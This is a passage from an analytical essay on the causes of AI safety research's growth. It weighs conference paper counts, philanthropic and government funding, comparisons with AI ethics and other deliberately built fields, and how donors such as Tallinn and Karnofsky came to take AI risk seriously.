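| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

AI safety's share of machine learning papers is more informative than the number of safety papers because the whole field was growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic that kept the same share of those papers would have grown about tenfold, and that growth would need no special explanation.

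In the table, safety papers rose 83-fold between 2019 and 2025, because the total number of accepted papers rose 4.5-fold and safety's share of them rose 18-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. The biggest jump was from 2023 to 2024, when a constant share would have produced 136 papers instead of 370. Using shares also makes 2026 comparable with earlier years, even though NeurIPS is missing. Headcounts also need to be compared with the growth of the whole field. A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis pointed to figures suggesting that the number of researchers improving AI's capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the number working on its safety. If so, AI safety's share of researchers fell while its share of conference papers rose.

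Much safety research is now about large language models, so safety's share of conference papers could rise simply because language models came to dominate the conferences. Publications on large language models grew by 886%, or about tenfold, between 2019 and 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. Safety papers at the three conferences grew 41-fold in the same years. The two counts cover different collections of papers, but the gap is big enough to suggest that safety outgrew research on language models as well.

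A second classification gives almost the same picture. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three, and found that safety's share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Both projects used language models from DeepSeek and could share their errors, which makes the agreement less convincing. But Silva and Oduro also ran a sample through a model from another family. The two models nearly always agreed about which papers to keep for closer reading, but agreed less closely about how central safety was to a paper. Where they disagreed, one of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and chose the original label 73% of the time.

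Silva and Oduro also counted papers on AI ethics, which concerns harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, while safety's share rose thirteenfold and overtook it in 2025. A general rise in concern about AI's harms should have increased both, so the cause of safety's growth was more specific. It could have been money, since AI safety had its own donors, or capability progress, since chatbots gave researchers new systems to attack, train and examine.

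The papers' topics fit the second possibility rather well. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and the control of untrustworthy systems together made up 1.3%. More than a third of the safety abstracts mention no harm. Many authors may find language models interesting, and some may have used safety vocabulary to describe work they would have done anyway. Paper counts are therefore a better measure of how far the field's topics have spread than of how far its worries have.

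The affiliations and acknowledgements in papers from the three conferences are the most direct evidence about money. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers listed a known safety organisation, training programme or donor there. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. The number of such papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%. Across all the years, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and 10 acknowledge the next most frequently named philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

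Most of the growth in conference papers therefore came from people with no visible tie to the field's institutions, which would also explain why papers jumped while technical staff grew steadily. These figures are a lower bound, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and probably missed about a tenth of affiliations. They also omit indirect effects. A doctoral student who took a donor-funded course and then wrote a safety paper at an ordinary university would count as an outsider, as would someone who followed up a question that a grantee had made respectable.

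Growth looks much slower under a broader definition. ETO counts any research that helps AI systems do what their makers intend without harmful side effects in real use, including work on biased data, noisy inputs and systems' ability to explain their decisions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number rose by 312%, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the rest was growing too. ETO's later figures, for 2019 to 2024, show growth of 66% for articles with an American author and 365% for those with a Chinese one. A reader could reasonably conclude from these figures that American safety research has not doubled, or from the conference count that safety papers have multiplied forty times. The question about ideas, money and capability progress concerns something closer to the narrow definition.

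### Money

Funding figures are harder to assemble because no single body collects them. The yearly totals below come from a public record of 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, whose compiler drew on grant databases, tax filings, announcements and similar documents. Open Philanthropy spent $1.19 million on technical AI safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, though most of the 2017 figure was its grant to OpenAI. Its spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and fell to about $46 million in 2023. For 2024, the grants database shows about $28 million and the foundation reports about $50 million, so it is unclear whether spending rose or fell that year.

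Until 2023 nearly all the recorded grants came from philanthropists, but governments have since become major funders. Recorded government funding includes about $159 million for the British institute and its predecessor, $74 million for a British research agency's programme on provably safe AI, $36.5 million for Canada's institute, $19.7 million for Australia's, and smaller sums from the United States and the European Union. Governments account for about $339 million of the $764 million in individually listed grants, and philanthropies for $415 million.

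These figures cover different kinds of funding. Canada's is a five-year budget and Australia's is a four-year budget, so the record includes the money before anyone spends it. Government and philanthropic funding are also sometimes hard to separate. For example, $5 million of a $20 million American science programme on safe AI overlaps with Open Philanthropy's giving. The record lists about $268 million of venture capital for safety companies separately from the grants, because investors expect a return.

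The government money cannot explain any growth before 2023, and it looks much more like a result of the events of 2022 and 2023 than an independent cause. It may well have been a mediator, with capability progress alarming ministers, who then set up institutes that hired staff. If so, the 135 people in the three government offices were hired because of both public money and ChatGPT.

### Whether money led attention

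If money drove research, papers should follow grants after some delay. Keyword searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, give a rough yearly measure of research attention. A search that counts each safety paper only once finds 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's technical spending peaked in 2021, when the paper count was lowest, and the count then grew almost elevenfold while that spending fell.

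Money could still explain the growth in safety papers, because research takes time. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plots the papers that came out of American federal grants. Output typically peaks two to four years after a grant begins, and the pattern is much the same for grants from 2011, 2015 and 2020. Two to four years after Open Philanthropy's peak in 2021 is 2023 to 2025, when safety papers took off.

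The timing doesn't distinguish this explanation from the release of ChatGPT, which would also have led to a jump around 2024. Researchers submitted their papers for the 2024 conferences between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, roughly a year after the release, and a new machine learning project takes about that long. The paper counts do weigh against the idea that papers track philanthropic money within a year or so, because the number of papers should then have dipped in 2022 and 2023.

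Another problem for the money explanation is that grants seem to add few papers. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss grants, reviews earlier estimates. Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, led to about one extra paper over the next five years. Hottenrott and Lawson found about one extra paper a year for public grants in Britain. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) warns that such studies disagree, and that output often levels off as funding rises. If safety grants worked like these, they could not have produced thousands of papers a year. But most of the studies compare established scientists who would have kept publishing anyway. Many safety grants pay for training and new organisations, and a newcomer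 who would otherwise have gone into finance may write papers for decades.

Comparing topics within the field seems to be a sharper test of money's effect, since some topics received far more grant money than others. Interpretability looks like a clear case of a topic that drew attention with little grant money. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while its listed grants total only about $1 million. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from those grants at the field's average rate of papers per dollar.

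Papers on AI governance do not seem to have kept pace with funding. Listed grants for governance grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but the three machine-learning conferences accepted only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years. Evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can do, had no listed grants before 2024 and about $97 million soon afterwards. Papers have not kept pace with that funding either, as the conferences accepted 55 on dangerous capabilities over the same eight years.

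Neither pattern holds up well. Governance grants mostly pay for staff, briefings and reports, and machine-learning conferences publish few briefings or reports. Public-policy research is also unlikely to count under ETO's definition. Governance money therefore appears to have outpaced papers largely because the paper counts exclude most of what it funded. McAleese's figures suggest that the money did have an effect, since non-technical staff numbers rose sharply and the number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" went from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

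The evaluations figure depends on how the compiler sorted the grants. McAleese lists METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, as founded in 2023, so they must have had funding before 2024. The British institute's $159 million, which is more than all the listed evaluation grants combined, is recorded as field-building, although McAleese classes the institute's 50 technical staff as evaluators.

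### The missing payrolls

Most of the money for interpretability research comes from company budgets and venture capital, which aren't counted as grants. McAleese lists about 120 people in organisations classed under interpretability. The two largest groups are the 40 at Anthropic and the 29 at Goodfire, a start-up that raised $50 million from investors. A million dollars in grants, spread over several years, could not have paid all 120 for more than a month or two.

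The record of grants omits a large amount of company money. It includes only $9.2 million from companies, all of it from a joint fund that the leading AI developers support. McAleese attributes 85 technical safety staff to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even at $200,000 each, which is surely too low, they would cost $17 million a year, before any spending on computing. Companies also publish a substantial amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and finds that, from 2020 to March 2025, a selected group of AI companies produced 255 papers on safety and reliability, against 438 from leading universities. The companies' share is 37% of the two groups' safety papers, compared with 29% of their papers on generative AI generally. At the three conferences, Google DeepMind's name appears on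 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

The omission of company spending weakens both readings of the timing. The view that money came first relies on Open Philanthropy's peak in 2021, but total spending may have kept rising afterward if the companies were hiring. The view that attention came first relies on interpretability, where the money existed but was not publicly visible. Deciding between them would require yearly figures for each company's safety spending, which no public source gives.

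Payrolls are also the funding most closely tied to capability progress. A foundation can fund safety research when AI is unimpressive, as Open Philanthropy did in 2015, but a company's safety team depends on investors and customers who want its models. For example, safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It then became the standard way to make commercial chatbots helpful. Papers on the method and its relatives rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, although the record of grants lists none for the method. This growth could reasonably be classed as AI safety growing through company money, or as product development that safety ideas made possible.

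### Why better arithmetic would not settle it

Even complete figures would not show what caused the growth, because nearly everything to do with AI rose in the same years. Between 2019 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences has a correlation of 0.96 with the total number of papers they accepted, on a scale where 1 means that two series move in perfect step. That does not mean that larger conferences made researchers worry about AI. The number of safety papers would probably correlate about as closely with grants, chip sales or newspaper articles. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, finds that safety publications have increased since 2016 and assumes that deep learning is part of the reason. That is probably right, but the count of publications does not support that explanation over any other.

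Comparing year-to-year changes instead of levels removes some of the shared trend. Safety papers on arXiv grew by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023, 146% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Growth was fastest in 2024, one year after the new government institutes opened, a little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, two years after the short-lived FTX fund's grants and three years after Open Philanthropy's peak. Which of these looks like the cause depends on the delay one assumes.

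The data cover too few years to show how long money or capability progress takes to affect growth in AI safety. The conference series for 2019 to 2025 contains only six annual changes. An analyst who tried delays of zero to four years for each cause would have 25 combinations, and several would fit six points well by luck. Studying topics or countries separately gives more data points, but the interpretability and evaluation figures show how much those points depend on how a compiler classifies each grant. Ideas also have no obvious yearly measure. Sales of *Superintelligence* or visits to LessWrong might be a starting point, but they would also rise when a new chatbot made people curious.

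Recent years are better documented, which makes growth look steeper than it was. The public record of events has five non-grant entries for 2005 to 2012 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. Some of that difference is real, but the compiler worked through recent announcements one by one and relied on retrospectives for the early years. The record also lists 24 organisations founded in 2024 and only 7 in 2025. Fewer may have been founded in 2025, or the compiler may not yet have heard of the newest ones.

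## Comparisons in which one cause was present and another absent

Yearly totals cannot separate the effects of ideas, money and capability progress, because all three rose together. Cases in which they did not all change together are more useful, such as a topic that had donors but gained little from better AI systems, or a neighbouring field that faced the same chatbots but had different funders. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843).

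In Mill's method of agreement, we compare several cases of the same outcome to find the one circumstance they share. If guests at a dinner fall ill and the oysters are the only dish they all ate, the oysters are probably the cause. In his method of difference, we compare a case with the outcome to a case without it. If the two differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. We know the shot killed him because he was in full health a moment earlier and nothing but the wound had changed.

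A factor shared by several cases is weak evidence of a cause when the outcome can come about in more than one way. One academic field may grow because of a rich donor and another because of a scandal, and the only thing they share may be that both founded a journal. The method of difference avoids this problem, but it needs two cases that are alike except for the suspected cause, and Mill doubted that history contained such pairs. No two countries differ only in their tariffs, for example, so the method can't show whether tariffs make a country rich. Even a perfect pair would show only that the cause was needed in those circumstances, because causes can interact.

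No two cases differ only in the cause being studied, so a comparison's value depends on how closely they match in other ways. It helps if the cause was present or absent for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. If donors choose topics that are about to grow anyway, their money will seem to cause growth even if it has no effect. An analyst also has to measure the outcome the same way in both cases, and neither case should affect the other. If ten researchers move from a smaller topic to a larger one, the gap between the topics widens by twenty, although nobody has joined the field.

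### Research directions within AI safety

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoning machine would act, however engineers build it. It had early ideas and early donors, and MIRI made it a main focus in 2013. At the ten conferences that *Whose Safety?* covers, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so output there stayed roughly level while the rest of safety research grew many times over.

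MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, although it had not run out of money. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) reported major donations in 2020 and 2021, spending of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and reserves of $16 million, enough for about two years. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. According to an earlier update (MIRI, 2024), its leaders judged in December 2020 that a more engineering-heavy programme they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The agent foundations team kept its size over the next two years, but MIRI did not try to expand it. By 2023 the leaders doubted that any alignment research would succeed in time, and they made policy and public communication their priority.

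This history counts against the view that ideas and money are enough to make a direction grow. It is weaker evidence of what more money would have done, because MIRI chose to stop. After MIRI closed the team in 2024, money did become a problem for former members. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one described being out of work for more than a month without securing a grant. A reader commenting on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024) said that a network set up for several former staff had received only fairly small sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn.

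Interpretability, by contrast, received only about $1 million in listed grants, but the same conferences accepted about 19 papers on interpretability and related work in 2020 and about 417 in 2025. Its share of safety papers still fell from 56% to 33%, because the number of papers on attacks on language models and defences against them grew faster. Interpretability did not need large philanthropic grants to grow, but it may still have needed money, since companies were paying many of the researchers.

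It is also unclear whether many of the new authors were worried about advanced AI. Only 2% of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, and the count treats any general insight into how models represent or reason about things as safety research, even if the model is a toy. Better AI systems are the simplest explanation for the increase, because researchers cannot look inside a language model until someone has built it. Agent foundations needs little more than pencil and paper, so better models did little to help it and gave its potential recruits something else to study.

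Learning from human feedback began as an answer to the safety problem that people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Keyword searches of arXiv find more than 3,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 on this and related methods.

Few of those papers still seem to belong to AI safety. In six years, the ten conferences accepted 398 safety papers on alignment training, the category closest to the method, and 761 on interpretability, although the arXiv searches find only about 1,200 interpretability papers. The contrast comes partly from the searches, because the one for human feedback is broad and the one for interpretability is narrow. But it also fits what happened in the companies, where a safety technique became an ordinary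 part of product development.

| Direction | Ideas from the safety community | Listed grants | Company spending | Depends on capable models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes | More than its paper count would predict | Little | No | About 6 conference papers in 2020, 8 in 2025 |
| Interpretability | In part | About $1 million | Large | Yes | About 19 conference papers in 2020, 417 in 2025 |
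| Learning from human feedback | Yes | None | Very large | Yes | Standard method for commercial chatbots |

In this comparison, growth is correlated with company spending and with dependence on capable models, but not with grants. Those first two factors are also correlated with each other, so the comparison cannot show whether researchers came because the models were interesting or because companies were hiring. It also leaves out indirect help, such as donor-funded courses that brought people into interpretability.

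### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety can be compared with AI ethics, a separate field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) say in *Studying People to Study AI* that both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as companies and governments put AI systems to use. They trace safety's intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Ethics drew on older research into the social effects of technology and gained momentum when systems already in use did visible harm. For example, Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and their work persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020.

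Both fields then faced ChatGPT and its successors at the same time. The counts in *Whose Safety?* show very different results.

| Papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |

Ethics grew only slightly faster than the conferences did. By 2025 it had 836 papers at the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences, compared with 1,255 for safety. Capability progress was therefore not enough on its own, and something particular to AI safety must have helped it grow.

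The definition of safety is one possible explanation. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, one that includes the reliability of ordinary AI systems and all research on explaining their decisions. At twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. By that measure the safety and ethics literatures were almost the same size, even though the count omits the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences, where safety papers were especially common.

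In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro compared their own labels with Roytburg and Miller's. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, they agreed on only 27% and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. So researchers largely agree on what counts as AI ethics but not on what counts as AI safety.

The narrower definition also makes safety grow almost automatically with language models. It counts research on tricking an ordinary image classifier as reliability, but research on tricking a language model as safety. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would appear to have joined AI safety without changing their skills, funder or opinion of the risks. The true contrast between the fields is therefore probably smaller than 38-fold against 3.8-fold. It is unlikely to vanish, because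 the narrow definition is also closer to what people mean when they ask why concern about severe harm from advanced AI spread.

Starting the count in 2020 may also favour safety. Ethics was already nine times as large by then, and the face-recognition scandals that helped establish it had already happened. A count that began in 2012 might show that each field took off when AI systems first gave it a vivid example, a few years apart. By Mill's method of agreement, that would support capability progress as the cause, though the kind of progress differed between the fields.

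The fields also had different donors, and the money came at different times. Safety had a committed foundation from 2015. Ethics had support from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and other established foundations outside the technology industry, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports that Gebru and Buolamwini received sizeable grants. But the large joint commitments came only after ChatGPT. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million to reduce AI's harms and encourage its responsible use, according to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. The Omidyar Network gave out the first $30 million, as Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that December. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several from the first group, announced another $500 million over five years, according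 to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

These promises nominally exceed all the individually listed philanthropic grants to AI safety, but they cover the arts, jobs, education and democracy as well as research, and the foundations will spend the larger sum over several years. The timing fits the money explanation, since the field with the earlier donor grew first. If grants lead to papers after two to four years, ethics should start to gain share in the late 2020s. If it doesn't, either the money went mostly to advocacy or grants affect paper counts less than the history of AI safety suggests.

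Differences in method may matter as much as differences in funding. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, against 69% of ethics papers, and ethics papers are about ten times as likely to include studies of people. A doctoral student with access to a new chatbot can test a hundred attacks on it within days. Finding out how a hiring system treats applicants takes longer and needs the cooperation of people outside the laboratory. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and found that the main obstacles to research on people were lack of time, money and access to participants. Better models therefore reduced the work needed for a typical safety paper much more than for a typical ethics paper, so capability progress could favour one field over the other without changing anyone's mind.

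The two fields are also not wholly separate cases. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within one field, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. Critics of AI safety have long argued that talk of extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If they are right, safety grew partly by taking resources from ethics, and the gap between the fields overstates the effect of whatever made safety grow.

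### Muehlhauser's case studies

Other fields that people deliberately tried to build provide more distant comparisons. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at several to find lessons for Open Philanthropy's new AI programme. He collected candidates from the foundation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions, his own knowledge and *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*. He favoured cases that resembled AI risk research as it was in mid-2016 and had good histories written about them. He read fairly thoroughly about bioethics and much more quickly about the rest, allowing himself less than ten hours for the conservative legal movement.

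His main conclusion was that the obvious ways for donors to grow an academic field often work. Fields have often grown after donors paid for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres. He also found that the share of growth that came from deliberate effort, rather than outside events, varies greatly between fields.

Bioethics, which studies moral questions in medicine, had both. In the 1960s heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment added pressure. Theologians and philosophers took up the work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, and the Kennedy Foundation funded a second at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools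 that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, but he says it is hard to be sure.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, compares bioethics in Europe and the United States in a way close to Mill's method of difference. European hospitals had the same disruptive inventions, but European medical societies kept their authority over ethical questions, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. The American Medical Association had left such questions to each doctor's conscience, so judges and legislators turned to outsiders. On this account, new technology was not enough, and bioethics grew where established experts had left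 a gap. The comparison is imperfect because American foundations were also funding the American institutes. It suggests that such a gap is a fourth factor, which an argument about ideas, money and capability progress can easily miss.

The clearest evidence that money helps a field grow comes from geriatrics, the medicine of old age. By the early 1980s it had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but few doctors for the number of people who would soon be old. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to concentrate on the field, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research, new centres and curricula. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money. But that is a judgement about what would have happened, and he does not compare American geriatrics with any country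 or specialty that lacked such a donor. People also already accepted that the population was ageing, so the foundation did not have to persuade them of it.

The conservative legal movement had donors' money both when it failed and when it succeeded. In the 1970s donors spent millions of dollars on conservative public-interest law firms, which won few important victories. The firms were organised by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation, criticised almost all of this approach. Several foundations then moved their money to groups with clearer ideas, such as the Federalist Society, a network for conservative law students and lawyers. A second generation of firms went on to win cases in the Supreme Court.

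Money was available in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference. Better strategy and better arguments can explain it, although Republican presidents were also appointing more sympathetic judges by then. A related project had succeeded from the start. The legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one.

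Muehlhauser's examples of failure are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Both had devoted believers and some philanthropic support, but grew very slowly. Muehlhauser noticed that their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Those scientists responded by excluding them. According to a cryonics advocate, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed the rules of a professional society to keep cryonicists from joining. The American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology.

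Muehlhauser stresses that these quarrels may not have mattered, because doubts about whether cryonics or molecular nanotechnology could work might explain everything. In that case, both fields had ideas and money but lacked the visible technical progress that AI had after 2012.

A collection like this will make field-building look more effective than it is. Suppose donors pay for workshops and fellowships in 100 young fields and 10 flourish, while 10 of another 100 similar fields flourish without donors. The donors have made no difference, but a reader of books on successful philanthropy will find the 10 funded fields that flourished and little about the 90 that did not. Muehlhauser's sources include an almanac of philanthropy, and his preference for well-documented cases adds to this bias, since historians mostly write about fields that lasted. Including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology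 reduces the problem only slightly, because even those fields survived long enough for people to write about them.

One successful movement in the collection, American environmentalism, depended much less on large donors. It grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, and very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970 had help from major philanthropists. Foundations gave early money to many of the movement's organisations, but Muehlhauser describes its success as relatively organic and even accidental. Together, the cases suggest that deliberate field-building can speed up a field for which there is already some demand. They cannot show how often it works, or how much of AI safety's growth it would explain.

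### A missing technology, a lost donor and a new chatbot

The risks of advanced nanotechnology are perhaps the best comparison for AI safety without capability progress. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the promise and dangers of machines that assemble matter atom by atom. Like AI safety, the subject had an influential early book and a small organisation devoted to it, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. It also interested the same people. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records a researcher at Bostrom's institute interviewing the Center's co-founder for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible or when anyone might develop it, and the foundation made AI a major programme instead. *A Comprehensive Analysis of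 the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) found that the technology was still at an early stage and that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature. No field like AI safety has grown up around it. The comparison strongly suggests that AI safety needed capability progress to become large. It does not show that money was unimportant, because nanotechnology also lacked a large donor, probably for the same reason that it lacked researchers.

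The collapse of FTX cut AI safety funding for a reason unrelated to AI, as a fair test of money's effect requires. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had announced about $160 million for AI safety and its other causes. Its grants to named AI safety recipients, made between February and August 2022, came to $18.7 million, and one estimate puts its total giving to the field at about $32 million. In November 2022 the exchange failed, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. Growth then sped up by every count of papers, though it should have slowed if philanthropy were driving the field. But the loss was modest, and other donors covered at least part of it. Recorded grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. The scandal also embarrassed effective altruism, so it may have made the ideas behind AI safety less appealing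 while it cut the funding.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The arguments for AI risk then drew more interest, though they had not changed. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky, who had been making the case for about twenty years, called for a worldwide halt to large AI projects, and for a week it was the magazine's most-read page online. Later that year, the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests for their estimates of the probability of doom. MIRI says it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year. This is good evidence that awareness of AI made the old arguments more persuasive, though GPT-4, a much stronger model, and public warnings from Hinton and Bengio came in the same few months. Because FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out in the same month, it is hard to separate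 their effects on the size of the field. If losing FTX's money cut growth by 10 percentage points and ChatGPT raised it by 30, growth would be 20 points higher, and an analyst would conclude that losing the donor had not mattered and that ChatGPT had mattered less than it did. Comparing organisations that lost FTX grants with similar ones that never had any would come closer to isolating the effect of the money, because ChatGPT affected both groups.

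## What donors and researchers say changed their minds

Comparing fields shows which conditions tended to accompany growth, but not how anyone came to work on AI safety or fund it. Five influential people have said publicly roughly when they came to take the risks of AI seriously, and why. Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky decided where much of the field's early money went, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and the journalist Dylan Matthews had dismissed the concern in print. For some of them, documents from before they changed their minds make it possible to check parts of their accounts.

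### A donor who began with the writings

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer with a background in physics, co-founded Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) reports that in 2007 he came across an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligent machines would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's other articles and blog posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in about 2009 at a Panera Bread in California, and gave the Singularity Institute $5,000.

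No impressive AI system had alarmed Tallinn. Computers could beat people at chess and recognise some speech, but the success of neural networks was still several years away. In May 2011 he told Karnofsky by phone that he put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits. In the transcript they edited (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), his evidence was what human intelligence had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He found it hard to imagine that the world would not change completely if machines came to surpass people as far as people surpass insects. He cited no recent AI result, and he doubted that large technology companies, with the possible exception of Google, would produce the important advances.

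Tallinn's case is therefore good evidence that ideas could persuade a donor without capability progress. Nobody in AI safety was paying him, and his fortune came from internet telephony. Money may still have played a small part, because the Singularity Institute's earlier donors may have funded some of what he read.

Ideas are a weaker explanation for how much he gave later, because his views stayed much the same while his giving grew. By 2018 he had given the Institute, by then called MIRI, more than $600,000 and was supporting 11 organisations. In 2023 alone, his Survival and Flourishing Fund granted more than $40 million. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said that improvements in AI keep making the arguments "more strong and salient". Hsu also introduced him as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so the same improvements may have made him richer. By 2023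 there were also many more organisations to fund than in 2009.

### A donor who waited for the experts

Karnofsky heard the same arguments in the same year and took about eight years to accept them. He had just co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he later led Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he says he accepted from the start that very powerful AI was possible and that its goals might not match people's. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the Singularity Institute's work was important. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he took this to mean that experts had strong objections he hadn't heard.

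Documents from the time support this account. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he wrote that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In the 2011 exchange with Tallinn, he said he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments at the Institute.

Karnofsky also objected that a powerful AI could simply report predictions and leave the decisions to people, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn replied that someone could easily attach a simple program that acted on the predictions. Karnofsky thought a machine could not feasibly learn general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. He expected people to work out what intelligence was and write the program themselves.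 Karnofsky and Tallinn still disagreed after a week of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the original call and was also doubtful. He thought concepts such as "friendly AI" might not apply at all to what people eventually built.

Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute and later studied the growth of other fields for Open Philanthropy, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

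Karnofsky's view began to shift in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that researchers had no concrete reasons for rejecting the risk, and that they mostly ignored it or avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. He had been waiting for a counterargument, which perhaps did not exist. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a real problem.

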